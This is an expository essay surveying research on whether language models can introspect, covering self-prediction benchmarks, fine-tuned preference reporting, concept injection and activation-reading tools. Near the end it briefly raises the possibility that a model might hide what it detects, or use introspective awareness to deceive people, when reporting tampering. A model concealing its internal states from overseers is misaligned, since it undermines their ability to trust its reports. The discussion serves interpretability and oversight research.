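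The model may also have run the task internally. To find the third letter of its answer to "What is the capital of France?", it can work out the answer, "Paris", and pick out the "r". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suggests that the trained models simply understand the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this question?" If so, the method resembles Byrne's rule BEL, because the model answers a question about itself by considering one about France. The method also predicts the model's own answers better than another model's. A model that wrongly thought the capital was Lyon would correctly predict that the third letter of its own answer would be "o", but would be wrong about a model that answers "Paris".

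Binder and colleagues report that when they changed a model's behaviour, the model predicted its new behaviour. This fits the idea that the model predicts its answer by doing the task, since a changed model would then get a changed answer. But the model could also have stored a description of its behaviour, which the researchers' change updated too. Either way, a model's correct prediction of its answer doesn't show that it can say why it gives that answer.

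Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked models about the reasons behind their choices. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and Macbeth chose the one with the higher score:

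$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of an attribute and $w_i$ is its weight, which the researchers picked at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings, so no one could guess his preferences from common sense. The researchers *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 of each character's choices, but never showed the models the weights.

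Plunkett and colleagues estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to report those weights. The models could not look back at their choices when reporting. Their reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, correlated with these weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

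So the models could state something about their choices that they wouldn't have learned from their instructions or general knowledge. They probably didn't work this out by imagining a single choice, because choosing one condo over another reveals little about five separate weights. They may instead have stored a description of each character's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices could also have disposed the models to report the right weights without introspection. Philosophers face a similar problem with stored beliefs, since a person can correctly say what she believes by repeating something she has learned about herself.

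Practice in reporting weights also made the models more accurate about preferences that the researchers had never instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This might reflect a more general ability, but common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports, since these weights were not random. Practice may also have taught the models how to put weights on a numerical scale. The experiment with random preferences is better evidence that models can report something specific to themselves.

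In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction with a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench. In one task, a model predicts which word will come in a given position in its answer, such as the fifth. In another, it gives clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess it. Models aren't allowed to reason in writing, so they can't write out the answer first. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

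Binder and colleagues trained the other models on the behaviour they had to predict, but Naphade and colleagues did not. The other models in the second study therefore had to predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar model, and a model predicting its own behaviour would easily have an advantage over them if it ran the task internally. The ban on written reasoning does not prevent this, because a model can do several steps of computation between reading a question and producing its first word.

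The benchmark also includes moral dilemmas. Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason about each one in writing and recorded how often it chose each option. They also asked it to answer without written reasoning and, separately, to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But in a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If the same happens in GPT-5.2, it may have predicted its reasoned choices by considering the dilemmas more carefully, as a person might if asked what she would decide after thinking it over.

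In a further experiment, they trained a small model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model got better at predicting those words when they asked what its first word would be, though they had never trained it on that question. This suggests that ordinary training can produce correct self-reports as a by-product. The model may have learned to connect each question with a word and then repeated that word when the question appeared in another form.

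### Injecting a concept

To test whether a model can detect its own internal states, researchers need to give it a state that it can't infer from the text or have learned about in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called *concept injection*:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept of bread.
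2. Lindsey then gave the model an unrelated prompt and added this vector to its activations at one layer. If $h$ stands for the original activations, $v$ for the vector and $\alpha$ for the strength of the injection, the new activations are $h + \alpha v$.
3. The prompt explained that researchers can inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

Three of Lindsey's four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness are that a model's report about its internal state must be *accurate*, *grounded* and *internal*. A report is grounded if it would change when the internal state changed. A model that has learned to describe itself as a language model does so accurately, but its description may not be grounded. The internal criterion requires the state to influence the report from inside the model, which excludes a report of repeatedly mentioning bread if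 the model produced it by reading its own answer.

The last criterion is that the report must come from a *metacognitive representation*, one that represents the state as the model's own. Suppose an injection makes a model more likely to say "love". In response to the question, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected a thought, because a tendency to say "love" wouldn't by itself make it answer "yes". He accepts that the answer provides only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

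With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept before mentioning it, and named it correctly, about 20 percent of the time. In one of the failures, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

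Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text of the conversation. The report was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. So a report can depend on an internal state and still misdescribe how the model came to act.

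### What do the models detect?

Outsiders can't inject concepts into the Claude models that Lindsey tested, but they can repeat the experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did this with 821 concepts and two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 percent. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model reported one. But even at the best layers for naming the concept, Qwen named it correctly only 14 percent of the time and Llama 13 percent.

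The models' mistakes suggest that detecting an injection is different from identifying the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

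Three further experiments separate the two abilities:

- The researchers made it look as if the model had already said the injected word. At Qwen's most affected layers, this raised the rate of correct identification by 18 percentage points, but raised detection by at most 11.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
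- They measured how soon a guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then arrive at the concept in some other way. For example, if the injected concept is bread, the continuing injection makes the models more likely to talk about bread, and so to guess it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people who notice something real in themselves and make up the rest. The monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich proposed for beliefs would instead copy a state's content into the self-ascription.

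Even detection depends heavily on the layer and the wording. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing, as to say that it had received one itself. At the layers where it mainly reported injections in itself, it sometimes accepted other strange suggestions. At one layer and strength, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

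*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined how an injection leads to a report. The researchers marked ten positions in a text, then injected a concept at one of them or made no change. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer was scored, so it could not use its own earlier words as evidence. Three small models found the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect.

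These results are impressive for small models, but Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common. When the labels for the positions were digits in a random order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even when the router heads still had information about the position. Uzay Macar and colleagues describe a similar route in *Mechanisms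 of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found that an injection activates features in early layers, which suppress later features that would make the model answer "No". They warn that the setting is highly artificial and that these mechanisms may not be involved in other self-reports.

Developers can also train this ability directly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a way to teach small models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. As Singh and colleagues point out, such training may give a model a mechanism for one task, so success need not show that the model already had a general capacity.

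### Unusual prompts and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues accept that reports of injections depend on internal changes, but they question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they did not alter the model's activations directly, but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

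Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials fairly well, but they often described these prompts as injections too. The researchers then let the models choose between a manipulated text, a manipulated "thought" and no manipulation. Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen usually chose no manipulation. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, had largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed this test. The simplest explanation is that these models can sometimes tell that something is odd, but not whether it comes from the prompt or from an injection.

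Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They think the report meets Lindsey's criteria if the change is internal and the report depends on it without simply translating it into words. This reply is reasonable for trials in which the text stays the same and only the activations change. But it doesn't help an outsider who wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model, because an unusual prompt may lead to the same report.

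Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition, *second-order computation*: the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Everything a model does uses its activations, so a report that depends on them need not be about them. For example, a model uses its activations to decide whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Similarly, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large might be as accurate as a system that really monitored itself.

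For this reason, Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their three-way test would not have met the condition. Researchers would also need evidence about how the model is organised inside, and ideally a self-monitoring process that they could disrupt without affecting the task it monitors. This matters for deciding whether a model has the kind of self-knowledge that philosophers attribute to people. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a particular report, because a signal can be reliable even if the system producing it doesn't represent its own states, as with a smoke alarm.

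### What an outsider may conclude

How much we can learn from a model's report about itself depends on how the model produced it:

| How the model produced the report | What an outsider may conclude | When the report should fail |
|---|---|---|
| It inferred the answer from visible text | Nothing she could not infer from the same text | When the text is misleading |
| It repeated a stored description of itself | How training led it to behave, or to describe itself | When its behaviour has changed but the description has not |
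| It ran the task internally | How it would probably respond to that prompt | When the real response takes more steps than it can run internally |
| It detected something unusual in its activations | That something unusual is happening, though not what | When the change is faint, or an odd prompt has a similar effect |

Researchers can find out which explanation is right by setting up cases where each predicts a different answer, as Kurdi and colleagues did when they gave people conflicting implicit and explicit attitudes. Suppose that training has taught a model to choose condos with low ceilings. Researchers could alter its activations so that it temporarily chooses high ones, and show it a forged record of past choices in which ceiling height made no difference. They could then ask what kind of ceilings it prefers. A model that infers its preference from the record should say it has no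 preference, one that repeats a stored description should say "low", and one whose report depends on its current state should say "high". An answer of "high" would not show whether the model had imagined a few choices or detected the preference more directly.

Even a report that depends on the right internal state may be weak evidence. Take a model that reports tampering in 20 percent of the cases where it has happened and in 3 percent of the cases where it has not. (A model that gives no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true rate of about 3 percent.) If tampering has happened in half of all cases, the probability that a report of it is correct is

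$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 0.87$$

A denial is much less informative, since it lowers the probability of tampering only from 50 to 45 percent. If tampering happens in just 1 case in 100, only about 6 percent of the model's reports of it will be correct. So a model whose reports of tampering are mostly correct in an experiment, where tampering is common, could give mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

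This calculation also assumes that the model does not tend to hide what it detects. Lindsey warns that introspective awareness might make models easier to understand but might also help them deceive people. Someone who relies on a model's reports therefore needs to know whether the model can detect the state and whether training has affected what it says about that state.

### Reading activations from outside

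Researchers can examine a model's activations directly instead of relying on its answers. Lederman and Mahowald used the *logit lens*, which shows which tokens would be most probable if the model's output were computed from the activations at an intermediate layer. In trials where the models had denied detecting an injection, the logit lens revealed a sign of it. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this difference. With other questions whose answer was no, injections had the opposite effect, so this wasn't just a general tendency towards "yes".

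Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic announced Activation Oracles, a method for training language models to answer questions about their own activations.

The main advantage of these tools is that they start from the activations, which rules out the possibility that the model has only read its own words. But a tool that writes in sentences can produce a plausible description that the activations don't support, as Qwen did when it guessed "apple". Researchers can check for this by injecting a known concept and seeing whether the description changes to match. Agreement between a tool and the model's own report is weaker evidence because both may contain the same mistakes, particularly if the same model produced them.

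*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises the question of whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than a method based on another model can. If it can, that would be a practical reason to ask the model itself. But if outside tools improve until one can read a model's activations with little computation and as reliably as the model can report them, the model will no longer have privileged access by Song and colleagues' test, even if nothing inside it has changed.
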